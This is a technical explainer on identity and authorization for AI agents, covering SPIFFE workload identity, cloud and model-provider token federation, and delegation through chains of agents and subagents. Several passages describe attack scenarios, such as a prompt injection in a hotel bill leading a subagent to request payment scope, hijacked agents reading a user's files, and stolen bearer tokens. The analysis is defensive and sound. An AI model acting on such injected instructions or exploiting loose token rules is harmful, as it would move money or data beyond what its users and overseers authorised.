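This flexibility lets AIMS work on machines without a TEE. According to the IETF notes, Rosomakho suggested at the June online meeting that device management software, which companies use to control employees' computers, could supply the signals for an agent on a laptop. A company could refuse the coding agent a credential if the laptop's disk wasn't encrypted.

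AIMS (Kasselman et al.) allows a credential to carry attestation evidence but doesn't require it, so an outsider who knows that a company follows AIMS still knows little about how carefully it checks its agents. A payments tool, for example, might be unable to determine whether the issuer checked hardware evidence or relied on an administrator's word. A required label for the type of check would help, even if AIMS left the choice of check open.

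AIMS does have one continuous check. Its monitoring layer can share warnings about a suspected token replay or a rise in an agent's risk level. At the June meeting, Lombardo described using audit findings to revoke an agent's credentials and start a new evaluation. If the payments tool detected ten payments to the same employee in an hour, it could send such a warning. Unlike attestation, this could catch a prompt injection, though probably only after some of the money had been sent.

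### Identity and behaviour

A common criticism of workload identity is that it shows what an agent is but not whether its actions are safe. Sharma calls this the "trusted identity, untrusted action" gap. In Sharma's medical example, an agent with valid credentials can still violate a policy that was updated seconds earlier. The criticism also applies to attestation, since an agent running exactly the approved software can still follow malicious instructions in a receipt.

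Identity systems are meant to establish who or what is making a request, not to certify behaviour. A bank checks a loan applicant's passport to identify them, then uses other records to decide whether to lend. Likewise, a certificate can identify a database or web server, but it has never guaranteed that either would behave well.

The reply seems right, but it means companies still need separate controls on what agents do. Nguyen and Husain tested such controls in the ATI experiment, adding rules that checked each database read and write after all the identity and attestation checks were in place. With the rules, the system stopped 71% of unauthorised changes to another organisation's records, up from 16%, and 75% of repeated transactions, up from 15%. The remaining failures came partly from gaps in the rules. For instance, the rule against repeated transactions looked for a transaction number,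 which some models left out of the request.

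## Using a workload identity at clouds, APIs and other organisations

The expense agent's certificate works at example.com's own payments tool because the tool has the trust domain's public keys. The cloud provider that stores the receipts and the company that runs the language model don't have those keys. Each also has its own accounts and permissions, so even if it could verify the agent's SPIFFE ID, it wouldn't know what to let the agent do.

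Two companies can federate their SPIFFE trust domains, but the large clouds and model providers mostly offer workload identity federation instead. The provider accepts a token from the platform that runs the workload and returns a token of its own. *Workload Identity Practices* (Schwenkschuster and Rosomakho, 2026, revision 06, 11 August 2026) describes this pattern in Kubernetes, SPIFFE, the major clouds, and the systems that build and deploy software.

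### How the exchange works

Suppose example.com keeps its receipts in a cloud storage bucket. An administrator first tells the cloud provider which issuer to trust, usually by entering the issuer's web address. She also writes a rule that links certain workloads to an account in the cloud. The expense agent can then get access in six steps:

1. The platform checks the agent and signs a short-lived token. The token names the issuer (`iss`), the agent (`sub`) and the cloud's token service (`aud`).
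2. The agent sends the token to the token service.
3. The service finds the issuer in its configuration, fetches the issuer's public keys and verifies the signature.
4. It checks that the token hasn't expired, that the audience is correct and that the subject satisfies the rule.
5. It returns its own short-lived credential, which has the linked account's permissions.
6. The agent uses that credential to read the bucket.

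The audience check matters because Kubernetes normally gives each container a token for the cluster's own API. If the agent sent that token to an outside provider, anyone who found it in the provider's logs could use it to access the cluster's API. Schwenkschuster and Rosomakho forbid using the cluster API token anywhere else, and recommend a separate token with a single audience for each provider.

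The cloud provider never observes the workload. Segat points out that a token exchange lets the provider verify only the claims in the token. If a careless registration entry gives a rogue script the expense agent's name, the provider will accept the script too.

### How AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft write the rule

OAuth's token exchange standard doesn't define how a provider should write its rules, so each cloud has its own format. If all three trusted example.com's SPIRE server under the address `https://spire-oidc.example.com`, the part of each rule that checks the agent's name would look like this:

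```
AWS:        "StringEquals": { "spire-oidc.example.com:sub":
              "spiffe://example.com/ns/finance/sa/expense-agent" }

Google:     assertion.sub ==
              "spiffe://example.com/ns/finance/sa/expense-agent"

Microsoft:  "subject":
              "spiffe://example.com/ns/finance/sa/expense-agent"
```

| | AWS | Google Cloud | Microsoft Entra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of the rule | Trust policy of a role | Provider entry in a workload identity pool | Federated credential on an application or managed identity |
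| Format | JSON conditions on the token's claims | Expression in the Common Expression Language | Fixed values for issuer, subject and audience |
| Patterns in the subject | Allowed | Allowed | Not in the standard form |
| Result | Temporary access keys for the role | Access token for the outside identity or a service account | Access token for the application or managed identity |
| Usual lifetime | One hour, adjustable from 15 minutes to 12 hours | One hour | 60 to 90 minutes for an application |

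Microsoft's form is the hardest to get wrong, but it needs an entry for every subject, and an application can have only 20 entries. If example.com's 40 departmental agents had separate names, the company would have to divide them between at least two applications. Google's expressions can combine several claims, which gives administrators more control but also more ways to make a mistake. According to Google Cloud's *Workload identity federation*, a company should generally create a separate pool for each outside environment, such as staging or production. Separate pools make it harder to confuse a test copy of the agent with the production copy.

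The new credential can outlast the token that the agent exchanged for it. A JWT-SVID lasts five minutes by default, but a thief who copies one with a minute left could exchange it for AWS credentials that last an hour, or 12 hours if the administrator has raised the role's limit. Deleting the agent's registration entry in SPIRE wouldn't cancel those credentials, so someone would also have to revoke the role's sessions in AWS.

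### When a subject rule is too loose

GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs for software projects, signs tokens for all its users under one issuer address. In 2023, researchers at the security company Datadog reported that some AWS customers had written trust policies that checked the issuer and audience of these tokens but not the subject. Anyone with a GitHub account could therefore run a job that obtained credentials for those customers' roles, including one belonging to the UK's Government Digital Service. AWS now rejects new trust policies for GitHub's issuer if they don't check the subject.

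The same mistake with SPIRE would do less damage, because example.com runs its own issuer and strangers can't get tokens from it. A loose rule could still admit the wrong workloads from inside the company:

| Subject rule | What it admits besides the expense agent |
|---|---|
| `spiffe://example.com/ns/finance/sa/expense-agent` | Nothing with a different name |
| `spiffe://example.com/ns/finance/sa/expense-agent*` | `expense-agent-test`, if it exists |
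| `spiffe://example.com/ns/finance/sa/*` | The payroll report and every other service account in `finance` |
| `spiffe://example.com/*` | Every workload in the trust domain |

Wildcards are especially risky if SPIRE creates registration entries from a template. Anyone who can add a service account to the `finance` namespace could then create a workload that satisfies the third rule, and no administrator would have to approve it.

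Even an exact subject may leave out something important. Schwenkschuster and Rosomakho give the example of a build system whose tokens include the code's branch, a separate line of development that may not have been reviewed. A company may trust its protected main branch to deploy software but not its other branches. If the rule doesn't check the branch, they all get the same access. This seems likely to matter more as coding agents spread, since an agent may push several unreviewed branches a day, and a prompt injection could influence any of them. Schwenkschuster and Rosomakho want issuers to make the subject specific enough that a rule can distinguish such cases without examining other claims.

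### Exchanging a JWT-SVID for an OpenAI token

Suppose the expense agent uses a model from OpenAI. OpenAI's *Configuring workload identity federation for SPIFFE* describes how the agent can use a JWT-SVID instead of storing an API key.

OpenAI requires the token to have a `kid` header, an issuer and an issue time, all of which the SPIFFE standard leaves optional. The administrator therefore adds an issuer address to the SPIRE server's configuration and runs a companion program, the SPIRE OIDC Discovery Provider, which publishes the public keys on the web. OpenAI uses only the OpenID Connect (OIDC) method of finding keys, so nobody has to log in.

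In OpenAI's settings, the administrator registers the issuer and links the agent's name to a service account:

```
Issuer:           https://spire-oidc.example.com
Audience:         https://api.openai.com/v1
Match:            sub = spiffe://example.com/ns/finance/sa/expense-agent
Project:          expenses
Service account:  expense-agent-prod
Permissions:      api.model.request
```

If she leaves the permissions blank, the agent gets everything the service account can do.

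When the agent starts, it asks the SPIRE node agent for a token with OpenAI's audience. The result looks like this before encoding:

```
header: { "alg": "ES256", "kid": "k7" }
claims: { "iss": "https://spire-oidc.example.com",
          "sub": "spiffe://example.com/ns/finance/sa/expense-agent",
          "aud": ["https://api.openai.com/v1"],
          "iat": 1796464800,
          "exp": 1796465100 }
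```

The agent sends this token to OpenAI's token endpoint, along with identifiers for the registered issuer and the service account. The request follows the OAuth token exchange standard, according to OpenAI's *Workload identity token exchange*. OpenAI checks the token against the settings and returns an access token, which the agent uses to call the model.

OpenAI's access token expires no later than the JWT-SVID exchanged for it, so it lasts at most five minutes under SPIRE's defaults. A thief who exchanged a JWT-SVID with a minute left would get at most a minute of access, compared with an hour or more at AWS. But each copy of the agent has to repeat the exchange at least 12 times an hour while it is working, and if SPIRE went down, the agent would lose access to its model within about five minutes.

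The administrator can avoid publishing the keys on the web by uploading them to OpenAI. But SPIRE's signing keys last only 24 hours by default, so someone would have to upload a new key about once a day, before SPIRE started using it. A company that did this would probably need to automate the uploads or make its keys last longer.

The exchange doesn't use proof of possession. OpenAI doesn't accept X.509-SVIDs here, although its *Workload identity federation* describes a separate exchange for X.509 certificates. A WIT would presumably fail too, because it doesn't normally name an audience. The agent therefore handles two bearer tokens, and a script in its container could steal either one. OpenAI's code samples read the JWT-SVID from a file, where such a script could also find it. OpenAI suggests fetching the token from the Workload API where possible, mainly to avoid stale files, and warns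 that any process able to fetch the token can try to exchange it. A proxy in a separate container could perform the exchange and keep both tokens away from generated code.

### Other model providers

Anthropic also accepts JWT-SVIDs, which can come from SPIRE or any other SPIFFE implementation whose tokens are compatible with OpenID Connect, according to its *Use WIF with SPIFFE*. As with OpenAI, a customer can publish the keys or register them directly. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many companies' models, also lets customers on its Business and Enterprise plans exchange workload tokens, according to its *Workload identity federation*. A company that uses models through AWS, Google Cloud or Microsoft can use that cloud's ordinary federation.

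A workload can do all of this without SPIFFE. Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* lists AWS, Google Cloud, GitHub Actions, Kubernetes, Microsoft Entra ID and Okta among the accepted issuers. On AWS, once an administrator turns on outbound federation, the agent can request a signed token from AWS. OpenAI's *Configuring workload identity federation for AWS* advises limiting that permission to tokens with OpenAI's audience and a short maximum lifetime.

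The providers accept the same kind of token but require different requests. OpenAI and OpenRouter use OAuth token exchange. Anthropic's *WIF reference* specifies a different OAuth request, the JWT authorization grant, and also requires the identifier of the rule that the customer expects to match. The providers' software libraries hide this difference, but it becomes an obstacle for an agent that might call hundreds of services, each with its own variation.

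### Services an agent finds during a task

Suppose the expense agent finds that a receipt from a hotel in Lisbon has no tax number, and it needs to call the hotel chain's service for reissuing invoices. Nobody at the hotel chain has heard of example.com's agents, so no administrator there has registered the issuer or written a rule.

Setting up each pair of organisations by hand works for OpenAI, which example.com uses every day, but not for a hotel where one employee stayed once. If 1,000 companies ran expense agents and each might need an invoice from any of 300 hotel chains, administrators would have to configure 300,000 relationships, most of which no agent would ever use. Segat lists interaction without prior pairwise set-up as the first requirement for a system that connects agents across companies, and finds that neither SPIRE nor workload identity federation meets it.

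An agent that can't use its workload identity will probably fall back on a password, an API key or an employee's browser session. Engineers have proposed several ways to avoid this.

### Trust domain discovery

Schwenkschuster and Rosomakho (2026), in *WIMSE Trust Domain Discovery* (revision 00, 3 July 2026), propose that a service should be able to find another organisation's keys from the name of its trust domain. Example.com would publish a short document on the web:

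```
{ "trust_domain": "example.com",
  "trust_bundle_endpoint": "https://keys.example.com/bundle.json" }
```

When the invoice service receives the expense agent's WIT, it would do the following:

1. It reads `example.com` from the token, which it hasn't verified yet, and checks that this is a valid domain name.
2. It fetches `https://example.com/.well-known/wimse-trust-domain` and checks the site's web certificate.
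3. It confirms that the document names exactly `example.com`.
4. It fetches the public keys from the address in the document and checks that site's certificate too.
5. It uses the keys to verify the WIT.

If the lookup for a trust domain's exact name fails, the service must not try a parent domain. Otherwise the operator of `example.com` could supply keys for `prod.example.com`, which another organisation might run. If an administrator has configured keys for a trust domain, the service must use those and not look for others.

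With discovery, the invoice service trusts whoever controls a web domain to name its workloads. An attacker who hijacked the domain, or registered it after its owner let it lapse, could impersonate every workload in it to services that rely on discovery. Discovery also requires the exact domain name, and at many companies a name like `example.com` is the address of the marketing website. Someone who broke into that website could then replace the keys for the payments system's callers. A company could reduce the risk by using a separate domain for its workloads, but it would have to rename any that already had SPIFFE IDs.

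Attackers can abuse the lookup because it begins with an unverified token. An attacker could send thousands of tokens with invented trust domains and make the invoice service request a document from each domain. Schwenkschuster and Rosomakho recommend limiting the rate of lookups and caching failed ones.

They also stress that finding a trust domain's keys isn't a reason to trust it, because anyone can register a domain for a few euros and publish a valid set of keys. For a hotel invoice, the verified name may be enough, because the hotel can check whether example.com paid for the room. The name would be little use to a bank deciding whether to open an account.

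This is still an early proposal. *WIMSE Trust Domain Discovery*, a slide deck from the July IETF meeting, included a question to the working group about whether it agreed on the problem. The IETF agenda listed the draft under proposed work that the group hadn't adopted.

### The MCP extension

The core specification of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) covers users interactively giving an application access to a server, according to its documentation. That doesn't suit an expense agent that works overnight, when no user is there to approve access. A proposed extension would let an MCP client authenticate with its workload identity instead.

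In November 2025, a contributor called PieterKas (2025), apparently Kasselman of the AIMS draft, suggested edits to a public draft of the extension's wording. One edit described the client as an autonomous workload with no user interaction. A reviewer objected that most customers who had asked about this ran services deep in a chain of calls that a user had started. PieterKas then suggested wording that covers both cases, as long as the client itself authenticates without a user. Under that wording, the expense agent could use the extension even when an employee's claim had triggered its work.

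The extension's main benefit would be a common request format. A developer could write the exchange once and use it with any MCP server that supported the extension, instead of handling one format for OpenAI and another for Anthropic.

It still seems to require set-up. The authorization server that protects an MCP tool would have to be configured with the issuers to trust, and would depend on each one to name its workloads correctly. According to Carleton, the proposal recommends relying only on signing keys that belong to a single customer. That would prevent a repeat of the GitHub problem, in which one issuer's tokens covered every customer.

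In August 2026, Carleton still described the extension as proposed. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, extensions normally go through an experimental stage and a beta before they become stable, so developers probably shouldn't depend on this one's details yet.

### The Workload Authorization Grant

Carleton's draft addresses platforms that host many agents for each customer. If example.com had 40 agents on such a platform and each used ten services, administrators would have to issue 400 credentials.

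Under the Workload Authorization Grant, the platform vouches for its agents, so example.com would need only ten approvals of the platform's issuer, one at each service. The administrator who gives each approval also decides what each role may do there. When an agent needs the card company's payments service, the platform signs a statement about it:

```
{ "iss": "https://example-com.agents.example",
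  "sub": "wimse://example-com.agents.example/agent/7f3d9a2e",
  "aud": ["https://login.cards.example",
          "https://login.cards.example/token"],
  "iat": 1796464800,
  "exp": 1796465100,
  "jti": "c41e...",
  "groups": ["finance"],
  "roles": ["payer"] }
```

The agent sends the statement to the card company's authorization server in a JWT authorization grant, the same kind of OAuth request that Anthropic uses. The server checks that the issuer is on its approved list and that the signature is valid, then returns an ordinary access token. The server must accept agents that have never contacted it before, whereas OpenAI's exchange works only with service accounts that an administrator has created in advance.

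This should be fairly easy for a service to adopt, because only the authorization server's token endpoint has to change. The payments service keeps accepting the same access tokens. The administrator doesn't transfer any secrets, and the platform can replace its signing keys by publishing new ones.

The card company has to believe much more than it would under discovery. It relies on the platform to say that an agent exists, belongs to example.com and has the role `payer`. Someone who stole the signing key for example.com's issuer could invent an agent with that role, and the card company would have to accept the new name. A separate issuer for each customer wouldn't help much if an attacker controlled the platform itself.

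The design works poorly with services that check only the subject and audience, as some cloud rules do. Such services can't read the agent's roles, so they would have to list every agent or admit all of them with a wildcard, which the draft forbids. Carleton lists this case as an open issue. The signed statement is also a bearer token, and the draft contains only a placeholder for proof of possession.

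The grant also would not get the expense agent its hotel invoice, because someone would first have to approve the platform's issuer at the hotel chain. The grant reduces the work of adding agents, but each new service still needs this approval.

| Proposal | Set-up before the first call | What the receiving service has to believe |
|---|---|---|
| Trust domain discovery | None for authentication | Whoever controls a domain on the web may name its workloads |
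| MCP extension | Apparently the issuer and a rule, at each authorization server | The issuer names its workloads correctly |
| Workload Authorization Grant | The issuer and permissions for each role, once per service | The platform correctly states which agents exist, who their customer is and what roles they have |

Carleton calls the draft exploratory and says it doesn't represent Anthropic's plans. Most of its sections are placeholders, including the one on security. It covers only agents that act on their own behalf, although its design should work with methods for carrying a user's authority.

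### Agents bought or rented from a vendor

In the review that Bu quotes, Sheffer wrote that workload identity suits agents a company builds, runs and attests itself, but is "much less of a fit" for agents it buys or rents. The customer may not be able to attest such an agent, put a WIMSE credential into it or control when its identity begins and ends.

How serious this is depends on where the agent runs. If a vendor sells the expense agent as a container image and example.com runs it in its own cluster, SPIRE can attest it like any other workload. Example.com might not know what prompt or model the agent uses, but it controls the agent's name and credential and can shut it down.

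If the vendor hosts the agent, example.com's SPIRE can't attest it, so example.com has to accept the vendor's statement about which agent is calling. Anthropic documents a way to do this for Claude agents that work in a customer's channels. The customer configures its cloud or gateway to trust Anthropic's issuer and to check that each token's subject belongs to the customer's organisation. At CrewAI, which hosts agents for other companies, each run gets a short-lived token for the customer's organisation and exchanges it with Google Cloud for access to Google's models, so CrewAI doesn't store a Google key.

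The subject check is critical in Anthropic's arrangement. If many customers' agents get tokens from the same issuer, and example.com forgets to check the organisation, another customer's agent might be able to reach example.com's systems. AWS customers made this mistake with GitHub. Carleton's separate issuer for each customer would be safer, because an administrator who forgot the subject check would admit only the company's own agents.

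Sheffer's objection is strongest on attestation. A token from the vendor shows that the vendor's issuer vouched for the caller, but it doesn't show whether the vendor recently changed the model or gave its support staff access to the agent. Hardware evidence could confirm some of this if the vendor supplied it and example.com knew what measurements to expect. Most customers will probably rely on contracts and audits instead.

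The objection is weaker on authentication. Companies already depend on statements they can't check, such as AWS's description of which virtual machine is running. A signed, short-lived token from a vendor is much better than a shared API key, because the customer can limit it to one service and see which agent used it. But the customer then relies on the agent vendor's word instead of a large cloud provider's, and a small vendor may deserve less confidence.

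Example.com can also rely less on the vendor. Bu suggests that the separate component for handling credentials would also help with third-party agents, and example.com could run that component itself. The rented agent would use the vendor's token to ask example.com's gateway to reimburse receipt R-5521, and the gateway would check the claim and make the payment with its own certificate. The agent would never hold a credential for the payments tool. If example.com cancelled the contract, it could cut off all the vendor's agents at once by removing the vendor's issuer from the gateway.

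This is harder in what Sheffer calls the "agent marketplace", where a rented agent may hire other vendors' agents. Example.com would have no contract with those vendors and might not know they were involved.

### Decentralized identifiers

Some engineers would give agents decentralized identifiers (DIDs) for this setting. A DID points to a document that contains the holder's public keys, and the holder doesn't need an account with a shared identity provider. A vendor's agent could use one DID with every customer and service, and a service could verify it the first time the agent connected. With some kinds of DID, an agent could also keep its name when it moved to another platform, which it couldn't do if the name were under the old platform's domain.

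The Agent Network Protocol, one of several proposals for communication between agents, uses the `did:wba` method. Segat notes that this method finds its documents over HTTPS, so it inherits the weaknesses of domain names and web certificates. It therefore relies on much the same evidence as trust domain discovery, and a company that already has WIMSE credentials would gain little from adding it.

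Other DIDs use a distributed ledger, a shared record that no single party controls, instead of the web. Companies would then have to agree on a ledger and on who may change its rules. Segat proposes a ledger for a related purpose, recording the keys and members of a federation of trust domains, but hasn't built it. The choice of ledger and the rules for access to it are still undecided.

Neither kind of DID answers Sheffer's objection. A vendor can create a DID for any agent, and the customer still can't see what the vendor is running. A service that receives an unfamiliar DID can verify that the caller holds a certain key, but it needs a trusted party to confirm who operates the agent. For most business uses, a known company's domain name is probably a better starting point. DIDs make more sense for agents that belong to individuals without a domain, or that need to outlive the platform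 that hosts them.

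## Carrying a user's authority through a chain of agents

Workload identity federation can authenticate the expense agent to a cloud or a model provider, but it identifies only the agent, not the user. Suppose employee 1182 asks the agent to reimburse a 180-euro hotel bill from Lisbon. The agent's SVID would contain the same name if employee 2207 had asked, or if nobody had, so the payments tool can't use it to check whether the requester is owed money.

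Google Cloud has the same gap, according to the IETF's *Identity Propagation Context*, an Internet-Draft from July 2026. Google gives each agent its own SPIFFE ID and ties its credentials to a key, but has no way to carry the full chain from person to agent to subagent through several internal calls.

One solution is impersonation, in which the agent gets a token that identifies only the employee. Existing services need no changes to accept the token, because it looks like her own. But the payments tool can't block the agent without also blocking her, and the agent's mistakes appear under her name in its log. With delegation, the token identifies both the employee and the agent. OAuth's token exchange standard supports both methods, so developers have to choose delegation deliberately.

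### Using an SVID to get the first access token

Once the employee has approved the agent's request, the authorization server sends the agent a one-time code through her browser. The agent has to authenticate itself to trade the code for an access token. Schwenkschuster, Kasselmann and colleagues (2026), in *OAuth SPIFFE Client Authentication* (revision 02, 15 June 2026), describe how it can do so with an SVID instead of a stored client secret. With a JWT-SVID, the request would look like this before encoding:

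```
POST /token HTTP/1.1
Host: auth.example.com

grant_type=authorization_code
&code=n0es...
&client_assertion_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:client-assertion-type:jwt-spiffe
&client_assertion=<the JWT-SVID>
```

The server verifies the JWT-SVID with the trust domain's public keys and matches the SPIFFE ID to a registered client. The token's audience must be the server's own identifier and nothing else. SPIFFE only recommends a single audience, but it is mandatory here so that no other recipient can reuse the token to log in as the agent.

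An agent with an X.509-SVID opens a mutual TLS connection and sends its SPIFFE ID as the `client_id`, which must match the certificate. An agent with a WIT-SVID signs a short proof using its private key. This proof has a different format from WIMSE's proof token, so the agent's software would have to produce both. The Janssen Project's authorization server already accepts X.509-SVIDs and JWT-SVIDs, but leaves the feature off by default because the draft may change.

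An administrator still has to establish trust between the server and the trust domain in advance. If the agent publishes its client details at a web address, the SPIFFE ID listed there can end in the wildcard `/*`, which is as risky as a wildcard in a cloud provider's subject rule.

If all goes well, the server returns an access token with these claims:

```
{ "iss": "https://auth.example.com",
  "sub": "employee-1182",
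  "client_id": "spiffe://example.com/ns/finance/sa/expense-agent",
  "aud": "https://hotel-claims.example.com",
  "scope": "claims:read payments:create",
  "exp": 1796468400 }
```

The `sub` claim identifies the employee and `client_id` identifies the agent, as AIMS requires. The audience is a subagent that handles hotel bills.

### Adding a subagent

Suppose the subagent runs in its own pod, so SPIRE can give it the separate name `spiffe://example.com/ns/finance/sa/hotel-claims`. The expense agent calls it with the access token above. The subagent shouldn't forward that token to the payments tool, which isn't its audience, so it asks the authorization server to exchange it. It sends the token it received as the subject token and authenticates with its own SVID. The new token might contain:

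```
{ "iss": "https://auth.example.com",
  "sub": "employee-1182",
  "client_id": "spiffe://example.com/ns/finance/sa/hotel-claims",
  "aud": "https://payments.example.com",
  "scope": "payments:create",
  "act": { "sub": "spiffe://example.com/ns/finance/sa/hotel-claims",
           "act": { "sub": "spiffe://example.com/ns/finance/sa/expense-agent" } },
  "exp": 1796465100 }
```

The `act` (actor) claim identifies who is doing the work. The outer `act` claim names the current actor, and the one nested inside it names the agent that came before. The payments tool can log the whole chain, but the token exchange standard allows it to base its decision only on the current actor and the token's top-level claims. The authorization server therefore has to enforce a rule such as "accept the hotel subagent only when the expense agent called it" before it issues the token.

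### One token for one payment

The payments tool may consist of several services, such as a front end, a fraud check and a ledger. If the front end passed the access token to the others, someone who found it in a log could use it to make different payments. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, revision 11, July 2026) defines a replacement token that lasts minutes at most and describes a single operation.

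The front end sends the access token and the details of the payment to a transaction token service. Each trust domain that uses these tokens has exactly one such service. The result might look like this:

```
{ "aud": "example.com",
  "sub": "employee-1182",
  "txn": "97053963-...",
  "scope": "reimburse.hotel",
  "req_wl": "spiffe://example.com/ns/finance/sa/payments",
  "tctx": { "receipt": "R-5530", "amount": "180.00",
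            "currency": "EUR", "payee": "1182" },
  "rctx": { "req_ip": "10.2.0.14" },
  "iat": 1796464800,
  "exp": 1796465100 }
```

The `txn` claim identifies the transaction, and `req_wl` identifies the workload that requested the token. `tctx` holds the details that must not change, and `rctx` describes the circumstances of the request. If an attacker inside the front end changes the amount to 4,000 euros after the service has issued the token, the ledger can compare the request with `tctx` and refuse it.

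Neither agent appears in this token, because the draft has no standard claim for agents. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, revision 02, 22 May 2026) proposes copying the `act` claim from the access token if it has one. Another claim, `agentic_ctx`, would record the number of hops, the agent that started the chain and the current agent. The transaction token service would update this claim each time another agent took over, but leave `sub` and `act` unchanged.

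Scheduled work is riskier because the workload may have to choose the user itself. An expense agent that processes claims overnight, for example, may have no token from the employee. Tulshibagwale and colleagues let it start a transaction for her by identifying her in a JWT that it signs, or even in an unsigned JSON object. The service has to authorize the workload first, but a hijacked agent with this permission could name any employee. Example.com should probably limit the permission to employees with an open claim.

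### Crossing to another authorization server

A transaction token is valid only in its own trust domain. If the payments tool pays through the card company, it needs an access token from that company's authorization server. Kasselman and colleagues recommend identity chaining for this, which takes two requests:

1. The payments tool sends its current token to example.com's authorization server and gets back a JWT authorization grant, a signed statement intended for the card company's server.
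2. It sends the grant to the card company's server, which returns an access token for the card company's service.

Carleton's Workload Authorization Grant uses the same kind of statement, but only for an agent acting on its own behalf. If both authorization servers trust the same login provider, a variant of identity chaining can start from the employee's login token, so she doesn't have to log in again.

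The table shows where each party appears along the way.

| Credential | Employee | Expense agent | Hotel subagent | Payments tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expense agent's JWT-SVID | Absent | `sub` | Absent | Absent |
| First access token | `sub` | `client_id` | `aud` | Absent |
| Exchanged access token | `sub` | Inner `act` | `client_id` and outer `act` | `aud` |
| Transaction token | `sub` | Absent unless the service adds it | Absent unless the service adds it | `req_wl` |
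| Grant for the card company | `sub` | Only if the server copies it | Only if the server copies it | Client that presents the grant |

The card company may therefore learn which employee a payment is for without learning that an AI agent requested it. That may be fine for an ordinary reimbursement, but a company with separate rules for agents would need the servers to copy the actors at every step.

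### Requiring permission for both user and agent

Identifying both the user and the agent is useful only if the receiving service checks both. Red Hat's *Wiring zero trust identity for AI agents* (June 2026) describes a demonstration of this check using Kagenti, an open-source project for managing agents on Kubernetes. In the demonstration, a user asks an agent to read a document. The policy engine has a set of departments for each user and each agent, and permits the request only if the document's department is in both the user's set and the agent's.

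Alice belongs to engineering and finance. An agent called `reviewer-ops` may read engineering and admin documents, and one called `summarizer-hr` may read only HR documents:

```
Permitted: Alice asks reviewer-ops to read an engineering document
  {engineering, finance} ∩ {engineering, admin} = {engineering}

Refused: Alice asks summarizer-hr to read an HR document
  {engineering, finance} ∩ {hr} = {}
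```

The second request fails even though `summarizer-hr` could read the same document for someone in HR. `summarizer-hr` couldn't read a finance document for Alice either, although she can read it herself. A new agent starts with an empty set, so even one called `summarizer-everything` has no access until an administrator writes a rule.

The intersection protects Alice only where the agent lacks permissions that she has. A third agent, `summarizer-tech`, is allowed to read engineering and finance documents, so an attacker who hijacked it through prompt injection could read everything Alice can read in the demonstration.

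A proxy beside the agent service exchanges Alice's login token for one that identifies both her and the agent, so the agent's code doesn't have to. Services also authenticate each other with SPIFFE certificates. Red Hat doesn't issue these certificates to users, because SPIRE is designed for workloads registered at deployment, while users log in and out all day.

Red Hat argues that a compromised service can't forge Alice's token and that a thief can't use a stolen token without a certificate. Both claims are correct, but an attacker who controls the agent service has its certificate and receives the tokens of everyone who uses it. In the demonstration's main flow, the certificate identifies only this shared service, so the document service can identify the agent only from the token. Kagenti can give agents their own SPIFFE IDs where the deployment allows it.

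The demonstration's token also puts the agent in `sub` and Alice in `act`, the reverse of AIMS and Raut's draft. Under the token exchange standard, this would mean Alice is acting for the agent. Either order works if one company writes all the services, but a partner that expected the usual order would look up `summarizer-tech` as if it were an employee.

Departments are also too coarse for expenses. *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* (Reece, revision 01, 30 July 2026) distinguishes whether an agent may perform a kind of action from whether its user is entitled to the particular resource. An agent with general permission to read receipts could be tricked into reading another employee's, an example of what is known as the confused deputy problem. Giving the agent all of the employee's permissions would prevent this, but anyone who hijacked the agent could then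 do anything the employee can. The payments tool should therefore check both that the agent may make payments and that receipt R-5530 belongs to employee 1182.

With a subagent, the natural rule is *U* ∩ *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂, where *A*₁ and *A*₂ are the permissions of the expense agent and the subagent. Each additional agent can only shrink the result. The token exchange standard doesn't let the receiving service consider earlier actors in its decision, so the authorization server has to calculate this intersection and write the result into `scope`.

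### How authority can grow along the chain

In the June review that Bu quotes, Sheffer objected that AIMS lets services exchange an access token for a transaction token and then exchange that for another access token. He called this circular and asked how the permissions carry over.

In the Lisbon payment, the subagent's access token allows it to create payments, and the transaction token narrows this to 180 euros for employee 1182. If the payments tool exchanges the transaction token for an access token at the card company with the scope `transfers`, the new token may work for many transfers of any size. Someone who steals the transaction token from inside the payments tool and can make the exchange would then get this broader access, unless the servers carry the amount and payee over to the new token.

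Sheffer also wrote that transaction tokens have no standard scope claim, but the current draft, revision 11, requires one. The transaction token service chooses the claim's value, which doesn't have to match the scope in the incoming token. In the example, `payments:create` becomes `reimburse.hotel` and then `transfers`, and software can't determine from those words whether `transfers` is narrower than `payments:create`. The draft also allows a transaction token to outlast the token that the service exchanged for it.

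An authorization server could prevent most of this by copying the transaction details into the new access token and setting that access token to expire no later than the transaction token. Revision 03 of AIMS doesn't require either step.

A later agent may also request more access than an earlier one gave it. Suppose the expense agent gets the hotel subagent a token with only the scope `claims:read`, so that it can read bills. A prompt injection in a hotel bill then causes the subagent to ask the authorization server to exchange this token for one with `payments:create`. The server should compare the two scopes and refuse, but it might check only that the employee may request payments and that the subagent is a registered client, and then issue the token.

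The payments tool would then receive a token with a valid signature, the right employee and an accurate list of actors, but it couldn't detect that the expense agent had allowed only reading. Reece identifies this as a general gap in token exchange, where the issuer's policy often enforces the narrowing of permissions and the receiving service can't verify that it happened. Inside example.com, fixing the authorization server is probably enough. But the card company can't inspect that server, so it has to trust that example.com has fixed it.

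### What the payments tool could verify at the third hop

This chain has three hops: from the employee to the expense agent, from the agent to the subagent, and from the subagent to the payments tool. Several proposals would give the payments tool better evidence at the third hop, especially if another company ran the tool.

Reece lists ten requirements for such evidence without proposing a mechanism. The payments tool should be able to verify from what it receives, without contacting the originating company during the request, that no hop exceeded the authority of the one before and that nobody substituted a different employee. Each call would add delay, fail if the company's server was down, and reveal to the company where its agents were working.

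Avoiding the call makes revocation harder, because the payments tool may not receive word that the employee has withdrawn her approval. Reece proposes signed revocation data that the tool stores locally and stops relying on after a set age. Reece also wants some actions to need a person's approval at the moment they happen, in a form that no agent in the chain can drop. The approval would cover one specific payment and work once. If the payments tool ran as ten copies, any copy that couldn't determine whether another had already used the approval would have to refuse the payment.

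#### The dual-identity credential

Ni and Liu (revision 02, 28 February 2026) propose a credential that contains the names and public keys of an agent and its owner. The owner can sign the agent's request before the agent submits it, for example with a hardware key on a developer's laptop. Alternatively, the owner can act as a gateway that reviews all requests, or answer a challenge from the identity server. Ni and Liu warn that a rogue agent might talk a person into signing, and that an attacker who took over an owner's gateway could forge approvals for every agent behind it.

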